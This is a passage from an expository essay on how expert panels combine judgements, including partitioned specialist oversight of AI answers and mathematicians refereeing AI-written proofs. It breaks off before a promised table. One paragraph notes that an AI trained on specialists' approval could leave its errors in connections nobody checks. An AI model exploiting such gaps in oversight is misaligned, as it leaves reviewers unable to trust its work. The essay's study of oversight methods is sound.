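4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose two specialists who are right 95% of the time and three generalists who are right 60% of the time judge a large number of proofs, half of them sound, and all five err independently. Each specialist agrees with the majority on about 89% of proofs and each generalist on about 67%. If the panel treats these figures as accuracies, each specialist gets a weight of 2.1 and each generalist gets 0.7. When the two specialists call a proof sound and the three generalists call it unsound, the majority says "unsound", but the weights favour "sound" by about 4.3 to 2.2. The specialists are almost certain to be right in this case, and the weights favour their verdict even though nobody told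 the panel who they were.

Now suppose that the three generalists share a taste for polished writing and give identical verdicts on every proof. They always form the majority, so their verdicts become the provisional answers. The method then estimates that all three are perfect and that the specialists are unreliable, and repeating the steps reinforces those estimates. It ends up giving the generalists more weight than a simple vote would, and adding more proofs would not correct this. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing (2019)* points out that most algorithms for combining answers strengthen the majority in this way, and so fail when the majority is wrong.

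### The answer that is more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues developed a rule that can overturn a majority on a single question, without test questions or a record of earlier verdicts. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The organisers then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the average prediction.

The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city, and they expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect other people to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group expects.

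The same reasoning could apply to ten referees who judge an AI's proof, with percentages taken from *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly! (2021)*. Six referees miss a subtle gap, call the proof sound and predict that 90% of referees will do the same. Four find the gap, call the proof unsound and predict that 60% will call it sound. On average, the referees predict that 78% will call it sound (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). Only 60% do, so "unsound" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 22%, which makes it surprisingly popular. The rule therefore correctly rejects the proof, although the majority accepted it.

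Suppose instead that the proof is sound, but four referees think they have found a gap because they all learned the same false version of a theorem. They also expect most of their colleagues to miss it. The votes and predictions are the same as before, so they don't show whether the gap is real, and the rule rejects a correct proof that the majority had accepted.

Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule finds the best answer the evidence allows if there are enough respondents and they all reason ideally from a shared understanding of how the evidence arises. They also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can do this, even with ideal respondents. The four mistaken referees do not meet these conditions because they misunderstand what their evidence shows. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or misleading evidence can make the best-supported answer wrong.

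In experiments with 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The questions about capitals were prone to the kind of error that the rule corrects, because each asked whether a state's largest city was its capital. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong about half the time. On ordinary questions, majorities would make fewer such errors, so the rule would have less to correct.

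The study included one group that resembles an expert panel. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, with 12 or 13 of them seeing each set of images, and the surprisingly popular rule matched the biopsy results better than the other methods did. Groups of that size are large for a journal or a hospital. With three referees, one vote changes an answer's share by 33 percentage points, so a surprising result may just reflect who happened to be on the panel.

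The rule's success on art prices suggests that panels too small to use it could compare the votes for a verdict with the share normally expected, instead of requiring a majority. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, because people expected less than a quarter of the votes to go that way for most works. The quorum rule for mammograms works similarly, but past results set its threshold. If only one referee in twenty would object to a typical sound proof, two objections out of five are strong evidence of a flaw, even though three referees voted to accept.

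### Authors' rankings of their own papers

All of these rules combine only what the panel members already know. An author may know things about a paper that no reviewer has discovered, such as which experiment barely worked. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers (2021)* proposed the Isotonic Mechanism to use some of this knowledge. A researcher who submits several papers to a conference ranks them from best to worst before seeing the reviews. The organisers then adjust the review scores to agree with the ranking, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

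If an author ranks paper A above paper B and the reviewers give A a 7 and B a 5, the scores stay the same. If the reviewers give A a 5 and B a 7, both scores become 6, the closest values consistent with the ranking. The adjustment is worthwhile because reviewers' scores are noisy, and a conflict with an honest ranking suggests that noise has reversed the order.

Authors will not necessarily rank their own papers honestly. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, explain that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly if each extra point is worth at least as much to them as the one before. A false ranking tends to pull an author's scores together, which is bad for someone hoping for one outstanding score. But suppose a conference accepts papers with scores of 6 or more, and an author expects reviewers to give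 A a 7 and B a 5. With an honest ranking, the conference accepts only A. Ranking B first changes both scores to 6, so the conference accepts both papers.

For this reason, Wen and colleagues recommend the mechanism for choosing best-paper awards. In past conference data, the chance of an award rose faster and faster as scores increased, which fits the condition for honesty, while the chance of acceptance flattened near the top. If each author can nominate only one paper, honesty is in the author's interest under an even weaker condition, that a higher score never makes the author worse off.

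Most papers also have several authors, whose rankings may produce different scores for the same paper. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment (2024)*, a trial at a large machine learning conference, discusses several ways to handle this. One goes through the authors in turn until every paper has a single adjusted score.

Wen and colleagues report that authors' rankings of their own papers correlate more strongly than review scores do with later citations and with the number of people who bookmark a paper's code on GitHub. Authors can influence both outcomes by promoting the papers they like best, so the correlations are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. ICML piloted the mechanism from 2023 to 2025 and adopted it in 2026 for a cautious purpose, to flag papers whose review scores differ greatly from their authors' rankings. The rankings can't show whether an author's best paper deserves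 acceptance, and an author with a single submission has nothing to rank.

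## Whether experts should discuss before they decide

A vote only counts the opinions experts already hold, but a discussion can change them. Suppose a statistician, a cardiologist and a pharmacologist separately read a report of a drug trial and then meet to discuss it. Before the meeting, the statistician wants to reject the report and the other two want to accept it.

The statistician might point out that the trial counted patients who dropped out as recovered. The other two check the table, see that this is true and change their votes, so the panel correctly rejects the paper. But suppose the paper is sound, and the statistician wrongly believes that its main test is invalid for small samples. The other two know too little statistics to object, so they defer, and the panel rejects a good paper.

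Both meetings turn a two-to-one split into a unanimous rejection, so an editor who sees only the final votes can't tell them apart. Without a meeting, a majority would have accepted both papers, wrongly in the first case and rightly in the second.

### Agreement within and between panels

The project that found no agreement between individual NIH reviewers also recorded what happened when reviewers met. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels drawing on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. Three members of a panel first scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half with the best preliminary scores, for about 15 minutes each. After each discussion, the three assigned reviewers announced their final scores and the other members scored the application privately.

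The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the scores within each panel, averaged over the four panels, and among the panels' average scores.

| Scores | Within a panel | Between panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Before discussion, only the applications later discussed | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| After discussion, assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
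| After discussion, whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Members of the same panel agreed much more after talking. Some of this came from the procedure, which required members who had not reviewed an application to score within the range the assigned reviewers announced or say openly that they were going outside it. But the gap between the assigned reviewers' own highest and lowest scores also shrank, from about 1.9 points to 0.9.

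Discussion did not bring the panels in the experiment closer together. Pier and colleagues conclude from a fall in alpha, from 0.231 to −0.052, that the panels agreed less after discussion, but those two figures cover different applications. For the applications that panels discussed, agreement between panels was close to zero both before and after. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores grew from 0.71 points to 1.31 (p = 0.051). However, a panel discussed an application only if its preliminary scores were good, which left those scores little room to differ. The wider gap therefore does not show that discussion drove the panels apart.

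If discussion revealed how good an application was, separate panels should have moved towards the same score. But members of a panel can also converge because they compromise, defer to a confident colleague or develop their own shared view of what the scores mean. One application had an average preliminary score of 3.0 in two panels. In one panel, all three assigned reviewers settled on a 4 after the discussion. The chair then added no new facts about the application but remarked that 4 was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, which led the reviewers to change their scores to 5 one after another. The other panel finished at 3.0.

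The NIH eventually funded all 25 projects, so the narrow range of quality may again have kept agreement low. But in a Finnish experiment, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications for health research funding. Pier and colleagues report that discussion did not make these reviewers' evaluations more reliable either.

Discussion can nevertheless decide who gets money. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* covers four years of reviews at the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Discussion moved 10.0% of proposals across a notional funding line at face-to-face meetings and 12.7% in teleconferences. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites figures of this size as evidence that discussion has a somewhat limited effect. But only 15% to 20% of the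 proposals ended up above the line. If half of the moves were upward, about a third of those proposals owed their place to the discussion, though nobody knows whether the changes were improvements.

### Whether the first speaker sways the others

If reviewers follow one another, the first to speak might have the most influence. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at ICML 2020, where reviewers submit written reviews before discussing a paper online. They selected 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had divided the reviewers. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for 755 of these papers, chosen at random, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the other 789. They later asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in, so that the same people would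 take part either way. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

Many reviewers did as the researchers asked, so the most favourable reviewer opened the discussion of 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second. If the opener swayed the other reviewers, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of them and 25% of the second group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the first group's acceptance rate is only one percentage point higher than the second's. Since the requests changed who opened the discussion on only about 44% of papers, the opener's true influence could be as much as a little over two percentage points, which is still small.

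This is reassuring for panels that work as ICML does. The reviewers had already put their judgments in writing, and they could read one another's reviews before anyone commented. But in an NIH panel, most members have not reviewed the application, and they hear three colleagues announce their scores before scoring it themselves. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, describe these members' scores as anchored to the announced ones.

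The trial is also weak evidence about forceful personalities, because the researchers chose who should speak first. In most meetings, someone volunteers to speak first. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an older experiment by Weisband in which randomly chosen first speakers had much less influence than those who volunteered. Everyone in that experiment knew the choice was random, though, and may have discounted what the speaker said. An assertive reviewer could also sway a panel without speaking first.

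### What discussion adds to an average

The ICML reviewers' scores moved closer together regardless of who opened the discussion. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups. If reviewers only move towards the middle, a panel could get the same result by averaging their original scores.

Stelmakh and colleagues cite a roughly comparable experiment on hospital care. Physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients and judged, among other things, whether medical care had caused the patient's complication. They then discussed each case in pairs and judged it again. Discussion raised the reliability of this judgement from 0.46 to 0.71 within a pair, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians in different pairs.

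Averaging each pair's scores without discussion would have worked about as well. If these figures are correlations, the average scores of two different pairs would correlate at 0.36 / ((1 + 0.46)/2), or 0.49, before discussion and at 0.40 / ((1 + 0.71)/2), or 0.47, after it. The physicians had clarified factual points as well as exchanging opinions, but a pair's combined verdict was no easier for another pair to reproduce after discussion.

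The *Delphi method* aims to keep the exchange of facts while removing some of the social pressure:

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, and may keep or change the first answer.
4. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the organiser takes their average or median.

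The Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's responses, can produce agreement without accuracy. Suppose three experts estimate how many weeks a trial will need to recruit its patients, and the true answer is 50. They first say 48, 60 and 90, for an average of 66. If each then moves halfway towards that average, the new answers are 57, 63 and 78. The experts agree more, but the average is still 66. Suppose instead that the first expert has good reasons and stays at 48, while the others read those reasons and move to 57 and 60. The average falls to 55. Delphi improves on averaging when people with poor information change their answers more than people with good information do.

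In 1999 the forecasting researchers Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who had not exchanged views in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so these results may not carry over to specialists judging difficult work.

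Evidence from research funding is much more limited. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* includes a 2010 study by Holliday and Robotin, in which five holders of American pancreatic cancer grants assessed ten proposals in three online rounds over 16 days. The study shows that a funder can run Delphi quickly, but it had no comparison group, so it does not show whether Delphi picks better projects.

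Anonymity also helps with only some mistakes. In the drug trial example, it would stop the cardiologist from deferring to the statistician's reputation, but it would not help the cardiologist see that the statistician's argument was wrong.

### Whether a further judge can settle a disagreement

Adjudication is the usual remedy when experts still disagree. Jafari and colleagues did not try it with the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies so differently, and they doubt it would have helped. They give three reasons, each of which applies to only some of the disagreements.

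One objection is that the psychiatrists had already practised together for 90 minutes, and that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent professional judgement. The grant panels show that this danger is real. But in that session the psychiatrists only discussed their disagreements about practice examples. They scored the study's 360 replies separately and never discussed them, so nobody could point out a sentence that a colleague had overlooked. A panel can also save its members' independent scores before any discussion, so that nobody mistakes later agreement for independent confirmation. To find out whether more calibration produces only conformity, researchers could train two groups of psychiatrists separately and see whether the groups agree.

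Jafari and colleagues also argue that the psychiatrists held different standards, so adjudication would force one of them to abandon a clinical philosophy. This argument is convincing for the scale that rated whether a reply made clear the limits of an AI. When Expert A gave a reply 4 on that scale, Expert C gave it 2 in 96% of cases, and each could explain their score. Another psychiatrist would only add a vote for one side. If 60% of psychiatrists shared A's standard, an adjudicator chosen at random would side with A about 60% of the time, and the verdict would depend on who happened to be available.

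The argument is weaker for other scales. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's score was only 0.20 for correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence. Different philosophies could explain some of that disagreement, but so could carelessness or gaps in knowledge, and the interviews can't show how much each contributed.

Their remaining objection is that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is a good objection when the question is whether chatbots should always remind users that they are AI, but many disagreements about a reply involve facts. Suppose a warm and sensible reply ends by telling a user with bipolar disorder to stop taking lithium immediately, which can bring on a relapse. Two psychiatrists skim past that sentence and give the reply 5 for correctness, while a third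 notices it and gives it 1. If an adjudicator points to the sentence, the first two will probably change their scores, even if their views on what makes a good reply stay the same. An adjudicator can therefore correct an oversight even when the panel also disagrees about standards in ways that no adjudicator could settle.

The organisers can often tell whether a disagreement is about facts or standards by showing each expert the others' reasons and asking whether the expert wants to change the score. If a psychiatrist who missed the advice about lithium now lowers the score, the disagreement was about a fact. If Expert C reads A's reasons, accepts every factual claim in them and still gives the reply 2, the disagreement is about standards. The panel can then report both scores, or whoever runs the chatbot can choose the rule.

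Other cases may stay unresolved because nobody has enough information. *Expert panel diagnosis demonstrated high reproducibility* (2019) examined panels that diagnosed children with chest infections or unexplained fevers. Panels of three left 11% of cases inconclusive. Expanding them to five or seven experts did not change that share, so further testing might have helped more.

Panel members can first judge every case separately, then meet to discuss only the cases that remain in doubt. Bertens, van Mourik and colleagues (2015) found in *Staged decision making was an attractive alternative to a plenary approach* that diagnosing patients in stages gave very similar results to full panel discussion, took less time and identified the patients who were hard to diagnose. But a panel that discusses only its disagreements will never reconsider a case in which every member independently made the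 same mistake.

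## Dividing the work among specialists

In most of the panels described so far, every member judged the whole work. A panel can instead give each specialist only the part that belongs to his or her own field. If an AI's proof has one step in number theory, another in geometry and a third in probability, three mathematicians might each check one step and together approve a proof that none of them could follow from start to finish. The panel would then have real reach, and not just a steadier opinion. This arrangement depends on three conditions:

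1. The work splits into parts that people can judge separately.
2. Each part has a competent judge.
3. If every part is sound, the whole is sound.

In the distributed premise-based procedure, which the philosopher Christian List describes in *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), small groups of specialists each vote on one premise, and the panel derives its conclusion from the results. Voting on the premises can give a different answer from voting on the conclusion. In List's example, three experts report on air pollution. Two believe particle levels exceed a limit, and two believe levels above that limit cause disease, but only one believes both. A majority therefore rejects the conclusion that current levels cause disease, even though each premise has majority support.

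A panel that votes on a conclusion can get it wrong even when most members are right about each premise. Suppose the conclusion holds only if two premises are both true, and each judge is independently right about each premise 70% of the time. When both premises are true, a judge accepts both only 49% of the time, so a very large panel voting on the conclusion would probably reject it. The same panel voting on each premise separately would almost certainly accept both.

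Dividing the work leaves fewer people to judge each part, so specialists have to be more accurate than generalists to make up for it. List found that the necessary improvement is often small. With 50 people and two premises, judges who are right 60% of the time as generalists need to reach only 64% as specialists, but with 52 people and four premises, judges who start at 75% need to reach 91%.

### Ruling out one answer at a time

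A specialist can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's disease is not cardiac but not know whether it is in the lungs or the kidneys. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements to measure how often an AI model answers multiple-choice questions correctly.

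In their method, each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that field. A "yes" gives them the full answer. A "no" rules out one wrong option, and because they picked the specialist at random, every wrong option was equally likely to be the one ruled out. The "no" answers alone are enough to estimate the model's accuracy, *A*, on questions with *K* options:

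1. When the model is right, it cannot have picked the ruled-out option.
2. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. The chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(*K* − 1).
3. The model is wrong on a share 1 − *A* of the questions, so it picks the ruled-out option at a rate of *d* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1).

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*d*

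For example, a model that is right on 70% of four-option questions is wrong on 30%, and on a third of those it picks the ruled-out option. The organisers see that it picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time and calculate its accuracy as 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%, without knowing the right answer to any question. The formula works even if the model strongly prefers some wrong options to others, because the randomness comes from the choice of specialist.

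However, the formula also multiplies the random error in *d* by three. With *n* questions, the variance of the estimate is 9 × 0.10 × 0.90/*n*, or 0.81/*n*, compared with 0.70 × 0.30/*n*, or 0.21/*n*, for full answers. The organisers therefore need about 3.9 times as many "no" answers as full answers to get the same precision. The general ratio is 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*, which rises when there are more options or the model is less accurate. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, the ratio is 71.

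The estimate describes the model's average accuracy and gives little information about any single answer. If the specialist rules out the option the model picked, the model is wrong. Ruling out a different option raises the chance that the model is right only from 70% to 78%.

Asking all four specialists the same question would usually settle it, because one of them should say yes. The full panel makes it more likely that someone knows the answer, but that specialist could have answered alone. A panel with only three of the four can reach an answer that none of its members could have worked out alone. If all three say no and the list of options is complete, the answer must be the fourth specialist's option.

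Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists' replies from the answer keys of existing tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano was right 78.0% of the time. Estimates of this accuracy from 300 simulated "no" answers averaged 77.0%, but their standard deviation over three runs was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 300 full answers. When the researchers combined the full answers with nine times as many "no" answers and gave the more precise estimate more weight, the average was 78.0% and the standard deviation was 1.6 points.

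The method performed poorly when a model had to sort Japanese company reports into 16 industries. The model's estimated accuracy was 19.4% based on full answers for a small set of reports, but 10.8% based on the "no" answers, with a standard deviation of about 16 points within each run. These experiments confirm that the mathematics works, but they can't show how reliably specialists would rule out answers.

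Yin and colleagues also used the simulated replies to guide two programs that design workflows for AI models. In one workflow, a model lists the medical principles in an abstract and then uses them to classify the disease. The workflows beat hand-designed ones on questions about science, mathematics and medicine. Yin and colleagues ran the programs with both the corrected estimate and the uncorrected rate at which a model avoided the ruled-out option, and reported whichever did better. On the science questions, one program reached 47.2% with the uncorrected rate and 42.4% with the corrected estimate. But the correction can't change which of two workflows scores higher on the same replies, so the gap probably reflects how the program used the scores, or luck.

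### Whether specialists would rule out answers at random

The formula can fail badly if specialists choose which option to rule out. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy. If specialists always ruled out the most absurd option, and the model picked it 2% of the time, its accuracy would appear to be 94%. If they always ruled out the most tempting wrong option, and the model picked it 20% of the time, its accuracy would appear to be 40%.

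People choose wrong labels unevenly. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, paid online workers to look at pictures, each with four random labels, and pick any label that was wrong. The workers favoured "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but favoured animal labels when the picture showed a vehicle. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes the overall imbalance between labels as relatively low, with a ratio of about 1.56 on one set of pictures.

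The workers' mistakes did more damage. Depending on the set of pictures, they marked the correct label as wrong 2.8% to 5.2% of the time. One image classifier was 64% accurate after training on simulated random labels but only 35% accurate after training on the workers' labels. Wang and colleagues found that mistakes were the main reason for such gaps.

In Yin and colleagues' method, the organisers decide which option to ask about, which avoids uneven choice but doesn't prevent mistakes. Suppose there are four options, and specialists wrongly say no to 10% of the cases in their own fields. About 3% of all "no" answers are then false, and the method estimates a model's accuracy as 64% when it is actually 70%.

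Doctors may be more likely to make the opposite mistake. *Medical errors as a result of specialization (2003)* reports an experiment in which 32 physicians from four specialities each worked through four cases. They tended to "pull" cases from other fields towards their own, and gave higher probabilities to diagnoses within it. A cardiologist would presumably claim cases that only look cardiac, and an AI model might wrongly assign the same cases to cardiology. If specialists claimed half of the cases that the model had wrongly assigned to their fields, they would not answer "no" for those cases, and the estimated accuracy of a model that is 70% accurate would rise to 84%.

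Yin and colleagues accept that experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that fields overlap. They also suggest extending the method to open-ended problems, such as finding the cause of a software failure by asking each engineer whether the bug is in their component. But two components can each work as designed and still fail together, in which case every engineer could correctly say no.

### Sound parts that do not fit together

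An error can arise when one field passes information to another. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way in September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigators received data on small thruster firings in pound-seconds but assumed the units were newton-seconds, so the effect of each firing looked 4.45 times too small. The errors added up over nine months, and the spacecraft reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned.

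A navigator could have checked every step of the trajectory calculation without finding a mistake, but a software reviewer could have found the error because a written specification required metric units. The loss was therefore partly due to inadequate checking of a single part. The navigation team had also seen discrepancies between its estimates for months, but reported them only informally. It consulted the spacecraft engineers about them four days after the loss, and the error was found two days later.

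Sometimes no part breaks any rule. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, examined 12 British treatment guidelines, each written for a single condition. They looked for pairs of recommended drugs that could seriously harm a patient who took both. They found 133 such pairs involving drugs for type 2 diabetes, 111 involving drugs for heart failure and 89 involving drugs for depression. The diabetes guideline mentioned only two of its pairs, and the heart failure guideline mentioned none. (Only about a fifth of the pairs involved first-line drugs, and the counts don't show how many patients come to harm.)

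Even the order of two good treatments can matter. *Cognition errors in the treatment course of patients with anastomotic failure* describes a patient whose surgeons repaired an abdominal aneurysm. Part of the colon then lost its blood supply, and when surgeons removed it they found a cancer. The reconnected bowel later leaked. Operating on the cancer first, while the blood supply was still normal, might have prevented the leak. The tumour was visible on the scan used to plan the aneurysm repair, but the doctors overlooked it because they were concentrating on the aneurysm.

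AI-written research may also be weakest where it combines different kinds of evidence. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports by an AI system that analyses data and reads scientific papers. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. These percentages imply that only 19 statements combined the two, so the exact rate is uncertain, though the gap is probably too large to be chance. Interpretations are also easier to dispute than calculations, so some of the rejected ones may have been defensible.

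### Accumulating errors over ten parts

Even when the parts fit together, a panel that judges more parts has more chances to make a mistake. If ten specialists each judge one part, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, each specialist would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The panel's final verdict can still be right when one of its judgements is wrong. If the panel rejects a work whenever any specialist objects, it approves a sound work 60% of the time but a work with one faulty part only 3% of the time. To approve the faulty work, the relevant specialist has to miss the fault and the other nine have to find nothing wrong. Most of the panel's mistakes are therefore rejections of good work.

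An approval is more trustworthy when more of the works are sound to begin with. If half of the works are sound and the rest have one faulty part each, 95% of those the panel approves are sound. If only one in ten is sound, the figure falls to 68%.

Putting three specialists on each part and taking a majority vote would raise the chance that all ten judgements are correct from 60% to 93%, if the specialists' errors are independent. But the panel would need 30 people, which may be more than some fields have.

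### Work in a field that has no experts

If an AI designs a material using physics that nobody has studied, at least one part of the work will have no competent judge, however the panel divides it. Specialists in neighbouring fields can still reject some designs. A physicist can reject a device that is supposed to produce more energy than it takes in, even without understanding how it works. But a design that passes these tests may still have faults that only an expert in the new field would recognise. People could become those experts, but at first they would have to learn from the AI's explanations, and might adopt its mistakes. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method breaks down when people can no longer give reliable feedback.

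Competent judges can be hard to find even when a work only combines existing fields. *Not real or too soft? (2025)* surveyed researchers who do interdisciplinary work on software engineering, and 14 of them described reviewers who lacked the expertise to judge their work. One participant said that reviewers from different disciplines sometimes ask for conflicting revisions. Authors have a motive to blame their reviewers, so the survey is weak evidence about how often the reviewers were wrong. But conflicting demands are a problem for the author even if each is reasonable by the standards of its own field.

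### Who could check the connections

The panel could add a generalist to check how the parts fit together. *Getting a balance between generalisation and specialisation in mental health services* makes a similar case for general psychiatrists, who can treat patients with several diagnoses without passing them between specialist teams. In the study of treatment guidelines, one general practitioner and two pharmacists found all the drug interactions without being specialists in the 12 conditions. They could do this because they had a standard reference book that lists which drugs interact. A generalist checking an AI's plan for an untried combination of drugs would have no such book.

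An extra reviewer can also improve a paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled two trials at a Spanish medical journal, covering 105 manuscripts. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). One of the trials, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), added the statistician to the usual clinical reviewers. This is good evidence that a specialist can cover a part of the paper that clinicians often judge poorly, but much weaker evidence that an extra reviewer can find conflicts between parts that are each sound.

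Someone who checks the connections between parts has to know what each part takes from the others and under what conditions it works, but doesn't need to master every field. For the Mars Climate Orbiter, that meant knowing which units the thruster data used, which units the navigators expected, and how often the thrusters fired. The spacecraft fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on its lopsided solar panel. For the next mission, NASA's investigators recommended training the navigators in the spacecraft's design, auditing the data that passed between the two organisations involved, and putting one manager in charge of the whole mission.

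The person who combines the specialists' work also needs to see the whole problem. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning (2025)* had language models split problems into smaller ones and merge the solutions. Mistakes in the smaller solutions often carried over into the final answer. But the model that merged them had the full problem and instructions to fix any mistakes, and it sometimes did.

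Specialists can make the generalist's job easier by stating the conditions of their approval. In the lung cancer plan, someone with no medical training could see the conflict if the kidney specialist wrote down the highest tolerable dose and the oncologist the lowest effective one. This works only for assumptions that specialists know they are making. The orbiter's navigators might never have thought to write down their assumption that the data was in metric units, because the specification already required metric units.

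Some connections between parts are too difficult for a generalist to check. If an AI's proof turns a problem about numbers into a problem about shapes, checking that step requires someone who knows both number theory and geometry well. A panel may need many such judges, because ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and some conflicts involve three parts at once, as when a patient can safely take any two of three drugs but not all three.

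Training an AI on the specialists' approval could make these conflicts a larger share of its remaining mistakes. The AI would learn to avoid faults within each part, because a specialist would penalise them, but it would have no such reason to avoid conflicts between parts, which nobody checks for.

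## Mathematicians refereeing AI-written proofs

Expert panels have their best chance of judging reliably in mathematics, because mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof and a referee who finds a bad step can show it to everyone else. But some proofs are too much for a panel to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years they were 99% certain that the proof was right, but they could not certify all the computer calculations it relied on, and adding more referees would not have made those calculations easier to check. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof in formal languages so that a computer could check every step. Jiang, Liang and colleagues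 (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, cite the formal proof as an example of what formal checking can do and how much expert work it takes.

### A trial without grading rules

AI systems can now write proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests these systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so that the systems can't find the answers online. The paper *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first batch of ten problems. The team posted the problems in February 2026 and kept its own solutions, each about five pages or less, encrypted until February 13. Only a human expert could judge the attempts, because a correct proof might not resemble the team's own. The team set no grading scheme and left the community to discuss the attempts.

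OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on February 14. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed that its answer to problem 2, a question in representation theory, was likely correct, but changed its mind after First Proof published its official commentary and other mathematicians analysed the attempt. A wider group of readers therefore corrected a mistaken first opinion within a week, but some of them already had their own proof to compare the attempt with.

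The trial was also hard to interpret because nobody controlled how much help the models received. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to clarify proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. Scientific American quotes Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set up First Proof, asking how anyone could then judge how much of the work was human and how much was AI.

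### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, in June 2026, First Proof ran the systems itself and organised the grading like peer review at a journal. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers considered human referees essential because AI can take unconventional routes and invent results. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses* built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls such a model many times and checks its work. One system failed to answer one problem because of a server error, which left 39 solutions.

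Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Each solution carried the name of an animal instead of the system that wrote it, and went to two or three referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the four grades:

- *Essentially flawless:* any remaining objections are about style.
- *Minor revisions:* there are a few errors that the author could readily correct.
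- *Major revisions:* there is a flaw that would take significant work to address.
- *Reject:* the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The editors told the referees to ask for minor rather than major revisions if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix a gap that nobody would need to review the correction. A comprehensible and correct solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. These rules settled in advance how much bad writing should count, as did the forms and editorial standards that produced high agreement in some studies of chatbots.

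The editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict for each solution. Seventeen solutions passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Together they solved seven of the ten problems. On problem 5, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on problem 4.

### How often the referees disagreed

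The published summaries give the referees' individual grades, or say that they were unanimous, for 24 of the 39 solutions. Counting them gives this table:

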